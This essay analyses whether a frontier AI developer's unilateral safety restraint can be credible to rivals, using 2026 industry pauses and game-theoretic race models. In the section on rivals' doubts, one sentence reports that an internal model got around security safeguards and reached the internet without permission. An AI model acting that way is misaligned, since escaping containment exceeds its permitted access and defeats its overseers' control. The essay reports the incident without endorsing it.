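# How an AI developer can make its safety restraint credible to rivals

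## What restraint is and what a rival would have to believe

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and several Chinese companies are behind them. They compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage in a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

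A careful developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, builds filters against misuse, guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, and checks whether the model behaves as intended. This safety work takes staff, chips and weeks, and a rival that skips it ships sooner. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, argues for slowing down because safety research needs time, and will still need it when AI systems do most of the research. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a company that declines to build the technology deprives people of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers.

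A developer shows restraint when, for the sake of safety, it forgoes something it could do to gain capability or market share. It might give up a training run, a release, a feature or speed. A company with no chips to spare isn't showing restraint by leaving a model untrained, because it couldn't have trained the model anyway. Restraint is unilateral when the developer begins it without an agreement that rivals will do the same. Carlsmith distinguishes two forms of it, which may look identical when announced. A company "burns a lead" when it is far enough ahead to spend time on safety and still stay in front, so the size of its lead limits how much time it can spend. It "drops out of the race" when it slows down even though others will pass it, which leaves the remaining companies free to create the risk it was worried about.

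### What an outsider can see

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, and that OpenAI had paused some of its work, but neither company was stopping. A competitor can verify some of these measures much more fully than others.

A capability missing from a product is the easiest kind of restraint to check. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that route risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A rival can check this by opening an account and sending such a request. But Anthropic still has the capability and gave up only part of the market for it. The same underlying model also runs Claude Mythos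 5, which Anthropic offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of the safeguards lifted.

Outsiders can also observe a delayed release, but they see only that the model has not come out. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its next model, and slowed the release. "Critical" means roughly that the model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given a one-line goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) makes clear that nobody outside the company knew when Astra had been due, so outsiders could not measure the delay.

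A withheld model is even harder to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a long report of test results) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model to date (Anthropic, 2026). It did not offer the model to the public. That summer the company disclosed an even stronger "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff nevertheless used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never means to sell, and if so, withholding it was hardly restraint.

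Outsiders can see almost no sign that a developer has halted a training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI described that pause in the past tense but said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) for its next model by at least six weeks.

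Money, people and computing power moved to safety work are no easier to observe. Competitors have only OpenAI's word for its estimate that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, and for its statement that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

So outsiders can see least where the stakes are highest. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe ever to release. Those models can already help develop their successors faster. Anthropic's November announcement addressed this with an experimental 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve later models, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training,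 urges AI guardrails*.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared the two measures using the group's model. He found that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thought this a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These figures come from one group's model of a process that nobody has yet seen completed, so I trust the ranking of the two measures more than the exact delays.

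The ranking is awkward for a company that hopes to be believed, because the company gives up less with the measure that makes the better headline than it does when its researchers go two weeks without using a tool.

### The rival's four questions

Suppose a developer named Alder announces in March that it has stopped training its next model until its safety tests improve. Its competitor Birch would like to slow down too, and looks for reasons to trust the announcement. Alder's data centers still draw full power, which could be due to customer traffic or the training run. Its latest chips arrived late, so it may have had little to train on anyway. Its investors expect a new product by autumn. Alder named no test or passing score in its announcement, so it can declare itself satisfied at any time.

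Birch needs to find out whether the restraint is happening, whether Alder chose it or was forced into it by delays or a lack of computing power, whether it will last, and under what conditions it will end. Real announcements have raised all four questions.

One commenter under StanislavKrym's post doubted that the restraint was happening at all. He suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have turned its chips to the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a fake pause after so public a statement would bring out a whistleblower, which is plausible but depends on someone inside knowing and being willing to talk. People can also distrust the company as a whole. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. China's state-run Global Times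 replied in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the same firms were speeding up in computing power and new models.

Within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, there was doubt about whether Anthropic's restraint was a choice. Anthropic said it was keeping the model from the public because cybercriminals and spies could abuse it (Davies, 2026, *Why Anthropic’s most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous*). OpenAI then sent its investors a note citing an analyst's suggestion that a shortage of computing power may have influenced the decision. The note gave OpenAI's 2025 capacity as 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's as an estimated 1.4 (Ghaffary, *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*). OpenAI had an obvious interest in that explanation, but it matters here because a real competitor offered it. Five months later OpenAI was open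 to the same suspicion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary safety pause with staff while demand for Astra, by then on the market, forced the company to stop new signups for its $200 subscription (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

Governments can also force a company to hold back. In June 2026 OpenAI limited a release at the US government's request, and Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A pause after an accident is a less clear case. Lotz reported that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, whereas Amodei stressed that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's delay may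 well have been voluntary, but even a fairly careless company would stop to repair a breach, so a rival learns less from it about how OpenAI behaves when nothing has gone wrong.

The pauses of 2026 were short. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after the Mythos Preview system card. This did not break its word, because it had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards. Still, the analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, cited the quick turnaround to explain his sympathy for cynics who treat such warnings as marketing. Astra reached customers within five weeks of OpenAI's August notice. Pauses of five or nine weeks are of little use to a rival deciding on a year's research budget. In February, Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them.

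Developers tend to be vague about the conditions for ending their restraint. OpenAI's largest training run was to wait for "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, bars the release of a model above a certain danger threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI's leadership decides when it has. Anthropic gave a rough date (January) and a purpose (better security and alignment). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he named no finding that would change his mind. None of these conditions mentions what competitors do, so a rival that slowed down in response would have no reason to think it had prolonged Anthropic's or OpenAI's restraint.

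### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. For example, two bakers on the same street, the *players*, each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, their customers buy on Saturday and each baker earns 10 units. If one opens alone, she earns 12 and her neighbor earns 5. If both open, they share the same trade and earn 10 each. But each baker also values her day off as much as 4 units of earnings. Her *payoff* is therefore what she earns, minus 4 if she opens, which comes to 8 if she opens alone and 6 if both open.

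A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what she expects the others to do. If her neighbor closes, the tired baker does best to close (10 against 8). If he opens, she does best to open (6 against 5). An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which everyone is making a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing her choice alone. This street has two equilibria, one where both bakers close and one where both open, and the bakers are better off when both close.

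The neighbor might instead be a baker who does not mind working Sundays. When she is closed, he earns 12 by opening and 10 by closing. When she is open, he earns 10 by opening and 5 by closing. Opening is his *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best for him whatever she does. To her, he looks just like the tired baker, because the preference that separates them is hidden. This hidden preference is called a player's *type*. Among AI developers, the types that matter are the careful company and the opportunist that would race once its rival slowed.

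### Being believed and changing the response

Suppose the tired baker hangs up a sign reading "Closed Sundays". If her neighbor is tired too, his choice depends on whether he believes the sign. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to her staying closed. Closing earns him 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average and opening earns him 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*), so closing is better once *p* is above one third. Evidence that moves him past that point changes what he does. If he is the baker who likes Sundays, no evidence will change his choice. Even if he is certain that she will stay closed, he will open and earn 12.

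A developer that hopes to slow its rivals therefore has two tasks. It has to be credible, which means giving rivals a reason to believe it, either because it would not have sent the signal unless it were careful or because it would lose by going back on its word. That belief also has to change the rival's best response. Miles Brundage connected the two in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He argued that outsiders may reasonably doubt that a developer's safety claims are true or will stay true, and that without evidence companies will cut corners to avoid being outcompeted, since it is easier to play it safe when you know that others are doing so. That holds for rivals like the tired baker, but Carlsmith pointed out that some actors may not think the dangers of AI are real, and that they will rush ahead whatever they expect others to do.

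Being fully believed can even hurt the company that slows down, because an opportunistic rival may see the pause as a chance to get ahead. After OpenAI delayed Astra, an analyst who goes by ChrisGPT took the slowdown at face value and told Axios that Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach AGI (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) if it did not commit to a pause internally.

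A developer can also change a rival's behavior without convincing it of anything about the future. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company that copies a safety practice to stop losing engineers does not need to trust Anthropic's next promise, because its own incentives have changed. Amodei was describing his own company's strategy and gave no figures. The mechanism also works better for practices that attract staff or customers than for halting a training run, where a rival benefits most by continuing to train.

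## When a rival's best response changes

Unlike the bakers, who knew what a free Sunday was worth to them, AI developers don't know what they would lose in a race. The people who study them disagree too, largely about how much harm a race would do and how much of that harm would happen even if only one company raced. An example with invented numbers shows the difference between these two amounts.

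### An illustrative example

Alder and Birch, the two developers from the previous section, each choose to be Careful or Fast. If both are Careful, they share the market and get 3 each. If one goes Fast alone, it takes a market worth 5 and the other gets nothing. If both go Fast, they get only 2 each, because they spend so much on keeping up with each other. Racing also does harm, which falls on both companies whoever caused it. Once either of them goes Fast, each loses *h*. If both go Fast, each loses a further *m*. Birch's payoffs are therefore:

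| | Birch is Careful | Birch is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is Careful | 3 | 5 − *h* |
| Alder is Fast | −*h* | 2 − *h* − *m* |

Alder's payoffs are the same with the names swapped.

Comparing the two entries in each row gives Birch's best response. If Alder is Careful, Birch gains (5 − *h*) − 3 = 2 − *h* by going Fast. If Alder is Fast, Birch gains (2 − *h* − *m*) − (−*h*) = 2 − *m*. The *h* cancels in the second result because Birch suffers that harm from Alder whatever it does. Birch's choice therefore depends on *h* when Alder is Careful and on *m* when Alder is Fast. In both rows the threshold is 2, which is what speed is worth to Birch before counting any harm.

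That leaves four cases. The table gives one set of numbers for each, with Birch's payoff from Careful first and from Fast second.

| Game | *h*, *m* | If Alder is Careful | If Alder is Fast | Birch's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 3 or 4 | −1 or 0 | Always Fast |
| Assurance game | 3, 1 | 3 or 2 | −3 or −2 | Same as Alder |
| Chicken | 1, 3 | 3 or 4 | −1 or −2 | Opposite of Alder |
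| Careful is dominant | 3, 3 | 3 or 2 | −3 or −4 | Always Careful |

When *h* and *m* are both below 2, the companies are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Going Fast is dominant for each, although both would be better off if both were Careful (3 each instead of 0). As with the baker who doesn't mind working Sundays, Alder gains nothing by convincing its rival that it will be Careful, because the rival will go Fast anyway.

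When *h* is above 2 and *m* is below 2, Alder and Birch are in an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt. A single racer does so much damage that Birch doesn't want to start a race, but if Alder is already racing, Birch loses less by racing too. Both playing Careful is an equilibrium, and so is both playing Fast, as in the example of the two tired bakers. A developer that wants rivals to follow its example must therefore hope it is in this game.

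*Chicken* takes its name from two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The game arises when *h* is below 2 and *m* is above it, so that one racer is bearable but two are a disaster. If Alder convinces Birch that it will hold back, Birch's best response is to race. Alder may still be right to hold back, because if Birch is going to race anyway, Alder gets −1 by being Careful and −2 by racing too. But Alder can't justify holding back by expecting Birch to do the same.

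If *h* and *m* are both above 2, Birch is Careful whatever it thinks Alder will do, so Alder doesn't need to signal anything.

### How sure the rival has to be

In the assurance game, Birch's threshold comes from the same comparison as the tired baker's. Let *q* be the probability Birch assigns to Alder being Careful. On average, Birch then gets 3*q* − *h*(1 − *q*) from Careful and (5 − *h*)*q* + (2 − *h* − *m*)(1 − *q*) from Fast. Careful is at least as good when

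*q*(*h* − 2) ≥ (1 − *q*)(2 − *m*).

The left side is what Birch saves by not starting a race against a careful rival, weighted by the chance that Alder really is careful. The right side is what it loses by holding back while Alder races, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for *q* gives the threshold:

*q* ≥ (2 − *m*) / (*h* − *m*).

With *h* = 3 and *m* = 1, Birch needs to believe there is at least a 1/2 probability that Alder is Careful. At exactly 1/2, both choices are worth 0 on average.

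The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous Birch thinks racing is. If *m* stays at 1 and *h* rises to 5, Birch needs to be only 25% sure. If *h* is only 2.2, it needs to be at least 83% sure. Alder can therefore persuade Birch to show restraint either by supplying better evidence about its own conduct or by supplying evidence about the danger, such as alarming test results from its own models, which makes Birch willing to act on weaker assurances.

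In chicken, Birch switches at the same fraction but in the opposite direction. With *h* = 1 and *m* = 3, Birch is Careful if it thinks Alder is at least as likely to race as to be Careful. Otherwise, it races.

### Restraint as a matter of degree

Real developers can delay a release by one week or ten, and devote 5% or 20% of their computing power to safety. Economists describe such choices with two terms that Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced in 1985 for firms competing in an oligopoly. Restraint is a *strategic complement* if Birch's best response to more restraint by Alder is to show more itself, and a *strategic substitute* if Birch's best response is to show less.

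Calculus gives the test. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of restraint the two companies choose, and let π(*a*, *b*) be Birch's payoff. Birch increases *b* until a little more would no longer raise π, that is, until ∂π/∂*b* = 0. If Alder then raises *a*, what matters is whether a little more restraint by Birch has become more or less worthwhile. The cross-derivative ∂²π/∂*a*∂*b* measures this. If it is positive, Birch's best *b* rises with *a* and restraint is a complement. If it is negative, Birch's best *b* falls and restraint is a substitute. (This assumes that each further unit of restraint is worth less to Birch than the one before.)

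In the example, Birch gains *h* − 2 by being Careful instead of Fast when Alder is Careful, and *m* − 2 when Alder is Fast. The difference, *h* − *m*, is the counterpart to the cross-derivative, so restraint is a complement whenever a lone racer does more harm than a second racer adds.

This can be true even in a prisoner's dilemma, where one developer's restraint can make outside pressure on its rival work when it would otherwise fail. Suppose *h* = 1.5 and *m* = 0.5. Birch gains 1.5 by racing against a fast Alder and 0.5 by racing against a careful one, so Alder's restraint alone doesn't change Birch's choice. But suppose a regulator or a group of large customers can reduce Birch's payoff from racing by 1. That penalty is large enough to stop Birch from racing only if Alder is careful.

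The best-known warning about substitutes comes from environmental economics. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires, perhaps to set a good example. In the model set out in *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003), each country benefits from the total cut in pollution but pays only for its own share. As the total cut grows, each further ton cut brings less benefit, so when one country cuts more, the others' best response is to cut less. The slope of their response lies between −1 and 0. If it were −0.4, an extra cut of 10 tons would lead the others to emit 4 tons more in total, and world emissions would fall by only 6 tons.

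Hoel also found that one country's early cut could even raise total emissions when countries are bargaining over an agreement and the cut changes the terms. He concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for an environmental group to press its government to cut emissions alone.

AI safety work can have the same effect. If the cyberdefenders with access to Claude Mythos 5 repair the weaknesses it finds, a competitor's careless release does less damage, so the competitor has less reason to hold back. The repairs are then a substitute for the competitor's caution, although they still make the world safer. The opposite holds for a danger that any single careless developer can cause. Alder's caution then does little good until Birch joins in, and Birch's caution does more good once Alder is already careful.

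Later work found exceptions even for pollution. Golombek and Hoel showed in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* that if one country's cuts lead to cleaner technology that spreads, other countries' emissions need not rise. A safety technique that Alder develops and publishes could spread in the same way, because it would let Birch be cautious while giving up less.

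Brandt found another exception. Suppose cutting emissions costs roughly the same everywhere, and one country privately learns that the cost is low. By making a cut that would be foolish if costs were high, it shows the others that their costs are low too. But the country that moves first tends to be the most optimistic about how the others will respond, so it is likely to be disappointed. A developer that pauses because it expects its rivals to follow should discount its optimism for the same reason.

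### The dispute over which game developers are in

Most writers on this question are thinking of the United States and China, though some apply the argument to companies too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two defenders of the view that restraint is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be extremely unstable if the race were close, because a country a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that a country that holds back is helpless if its rival secretly builds a controllable superintelligence, so holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

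The essay's reply uses a small model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side loses control with probability *p*, and everyone suffers a catastrophe of size *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *W*. The expected value of building while the other side refrains is therefore (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). The players are in an assurance game above that threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

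Ash's 50% threshold is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. By their estimates, joint restraint could be stable if they consider catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

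The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, which is surprising, since that is what Aschenbrenner and Ash fear most. It is absent because the line depends only on what a player does when its rival refrains. But if a player isn't sure that its rival is refraining, the fear of losing raises how confident it must be before it will hold back. So the essay shows that a stable agreement can exist, but Aschenbrenner's worry about secret breakouts still bears on whether anyone would trust it.

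The ratio of *D* to *W* is also open to argument. A commenter under the essay pointed out that for an individual decision-maker, fast progress could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The payoffs depend on the harm as the player counts it, which for a company's leaders may be much less than the harm to the world.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, draws a similar dividing line. In its model, a country that speeds up alone has a better chance of reaching AGI first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the increase in that chance, multiplied by the difference in value between coming first and coming second, is larger than the shared harm from a hurried AGI. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. For instance, if speeding up adds 20 percentage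 points to a country's chance and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, the shared harm has to be more than 2 for the countries to be in an assurance game.

Both models assume that one racer is enough to cause the whole shared harm. In terms of Alder and Birch, *m* is zero, so racing is always the best response to a rival that races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption a little. In its model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, and a state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning safely. Pausing lowers the risk for everyone, though not by much.

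Their formulas show how bad a player must think losing control would be for each game to apply. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner gets everything, and there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. With little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the states race if they think losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If the uncertainty is twice as large, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide who wins.

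The August essay sets a stricter condition for stable joint restraint. At the same 15% risk, catastrophe must be about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. One reason it is stricter is that a state that refrains in the essay's model gives up superintelligence altogether, while a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model may still build it first. The same two companies could therefore be in an assurance game over a six-week delay and a prisoner's dilemma over a promise never to build, so people who disagree about the AI race may both be right if they mean different kinds of restraint.

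In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that even a great danger may not restrain the players. He models a race already under way, in which each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. Because the catastrophe would harm both sides equally, that harm cancels out of the decision to deploy or wait. The second row of Birch's payoffs has the same feature. With *h* = 3 and *m* = 1, Birch gets −2 by racing against a fast Alder and −3 by holding back. With *h* = 100, the payoffs are −99 and −100, so Birch still races. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and he finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

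In both Tan's model and the RAND researchers' model, racing is the best response to a rival that is certain to race. They disagree about *q*, or whether the rival's choice is still open. If Tan is right that it isn't, Alder can't slow Birch by talking about how bad a disaster would be. Alder would have to make Birch less certain that Alder will race, or show that a second racer makes the disaster considerably more likely, which matters because *m* doesn't cancel.

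Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, don't believe any rival is certain to race, so they take no position on what a country should do if one were. They also argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that it has to. Writing in July 2025, they denied that states were racing yet, pointing to modest government investment and to staff who still moved between leading labs and countries. That evidence is less reassuring about companies, which can race each other without government help.

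Their payoff tables don't fully support their argument. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma that gives 4 for racing alone, 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each if both race and 0 for restraint alone. They lower the 2 to 1 because a race is so dangerous, and the 4 to 3 because winning may not bring lasting domination. Racing alone is then exactly as good as joint restraint, but racing is still better against a rival that races, so a player with any doubt about its rival would race. To get a real assurance game, they need to account for the possibility that extinction is far worse than domination by a rival, which they mention but set aside.

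Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage must also accept that the race is extremely dangerous, since an advantage that large raises the risk of both war between great powers and loss of control. They call the result a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game.

Companies may face a worse game than states do. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes AI development as a collective action problem in which even well-meaning companies may be unable to afford better practices. A company also bears only a small part of the harm when criminals misuse its product, so *h* is low for misuse, and the prisoner's dilemma fits unless lawsuits or regulators raise the company's costs. The assurance game is a better fit for a loss of control that would ruin the developer along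 with everyone else, at least when the developer's leaders believe what they say about the odds.

The two players' best responses can also differ. If Alder puts *h* at 3 and Birch is one of the skeptics Carlsmith described, only Alder would answer restraint with restraint.

### Playing more than once

A prisoner's dilemma doesn't rule out restraint if the same companies meet again and again. Suppose *h* and *m* are both 1, and Alder and Birch choose again each quarter. Each starts Careful and stays Careful as long as the other does. If either goes Fast, both go Fast from then on. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*.

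Let δ be the weight Birch gives to next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. δ is lower if Birch is impatient or doubts that there will be a next quarter. If Birch stays Careful, it gets 3 every quarter, for a total worth 3/(1 − δ). If it races, it gets 4 once and 0 afterwards. Staying Careful is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/4. For other values of *h* and *m* in the prisoner's dilemma, the condition is δ ≥ (2 − *h*)/(3 + *m*). The threat is believable because once Birch expects Alder to race forever, Birch's best response is to race too.

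The arrangement depends on Alder noticing when Birch races. If Birch can race for two quarters before Alder finds out, it collects 4 twice, and δ has to be at least 1/2. If Birch can hide its racing for a year, δ has to be at least about 0.71. This is a serious problem for restraint that outsiders can hardly see, such as a halted training run. Abraham and colleagues make the same point about countries, which can punish a rival for speeding up only if they can detect it.

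Cooperation also depends on whether the companies know when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, they will race in that round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. The threat of punishment then has no force in the round before, so they will race in that one too, and so on back to the first. If the end is uncertain, the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient companies can keep cooperating.

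Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI arrives with some probability in each round and that its arrival ends the game. Countries can then sustain restraint more easily if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and if they earn more in the meantime when both are cautious than when both rush. But AGI may be getting closer, which would leave less time to punish a country that races. If Birch is perfectly patient but thinks there is an 80% chance that this quarter is the last, its δ is 0.2, which is below 1/4, so it races. Restraint that depends on repeated play is therefore most likely to fail just before the most dangerous systems appear.

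*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as starting from a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, repeated play makes the competition worse, as does the prospect of sudden new weapons or preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

A grim trigger also requires Alder to be willing to stop being careful. If Alder promises to stay Careful whatever happens, and keeps its promise, Birch can collect 4 every quarter without being punished.

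## What models of AI races predict

Alder and Birch started level and had only two choices each. Real developers can cut safety a little or a lot, one of them may be months ahead, and each has incomplete information about several rivals. Economists and AI safety researchers have built models of races with these features. In nearly all of them, competition makes developers less careful. Once rivals know that one developer will hold back, they slow down too in some models and overtake it in others.

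### How much safety a leader can afford

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its chosen *s*. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

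Suppose Alder and Birch know each other's capabilities, and Alder leads by Δ. Birch can still win by setting its safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is Alder's safety level. Birch's payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets Alder win. Birch therefore does better by overtaking when *s* is above Δ/*e*. Alder sets its safety at exactly Δ/*e*, the highest level that gives Birch no reason to overtake.

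With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, Alder's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If Alder instead binds itself to complete safety and Birch believes it, Birch chooses a safety level just under 0.7 and wins the race, and the risk falls to just over 30%.

With a lead of 0.7, the same promise raises the risk from 30% to 70%, because Alder would have won with a safety level of 0.7, while Birch has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to catch up. In Carlsmith's terms, a leader that sets its safety at Δ/*e* is burning its lead, and one that promises more is dropping out of the race. In this model, dropping out helps only if the leader was barely ahead.

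### Knowing how close the rivals are

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three states of knowledge. The table applies their equations with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, so the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| What teams know about capability | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 60% |
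| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the top row, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. This gives *s* = 1 with two teams and *s* = 0.4 with five.

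A team that knows only its own capability takes big safety risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, close contests are dangerous, because a leader that knows it is barely ahead can take few precautions without losing its lead. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information can make a race more dangerous. Which of these two cases is riskier depends on the model's parameters, though. With two teams and both *e* and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

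The result also depends on the better performer always winning. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) made the outcome partly a matter of luck. Public information can then lower the risk as well as raise it, since teams that learn they are far apart stop cutting corners. In one example, publishing capabilities raises the risk only if a team whose lead is half of what it would gain by dropping all precautions wins at least about 95% of the time. If luck matters more than that, publishing them lowers the risk. They still found that the race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but real developers know something about their own models.

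### When a rival can see a slowdown and answer it

The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so none can respond to what another does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while each watches the other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

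Suppose a unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, a unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. Racing together then adds 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 to the growth rate of profits, compared with keeping pace with safety. For one firm alone, speed is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The outcome depends on where the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes, averaged in a suitable way over the race) falls relative to these two numbers:

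- Below 0.5, both firms prefer a race to joint restraint, so joint restraint can't last.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the firms are in an assurance game, so joint restraint and permanent racing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh worked through a middle-range case, with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead. If the leader races, its payoff is 0.345. If it slows until the rival catches up, and then resumes racing because the rival hasn't slowed, it gets 0.340. If the rival matches its pace instead, the leader gets about 0.370, calculated from their formulas. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the chance that the rival will match its pace is more than about 17%. This threshold is much lower than Birch's one half in the earlier example,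 mainly because this leader can go back to racing after losing only a small lead.

The slowdown has to start early. A leader whose AI systems are already far ahead of safety research would have to wait a long time for that research to catch up, and would be at risk throughout, so in the model it keeps racing.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, as it did in the repeated game between Alder and Birch. In the middle range, joint restraint lasts only if each firm sees the other's new models soon enough. Rivals see a model later when its developer uses it internally before disclosing it, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

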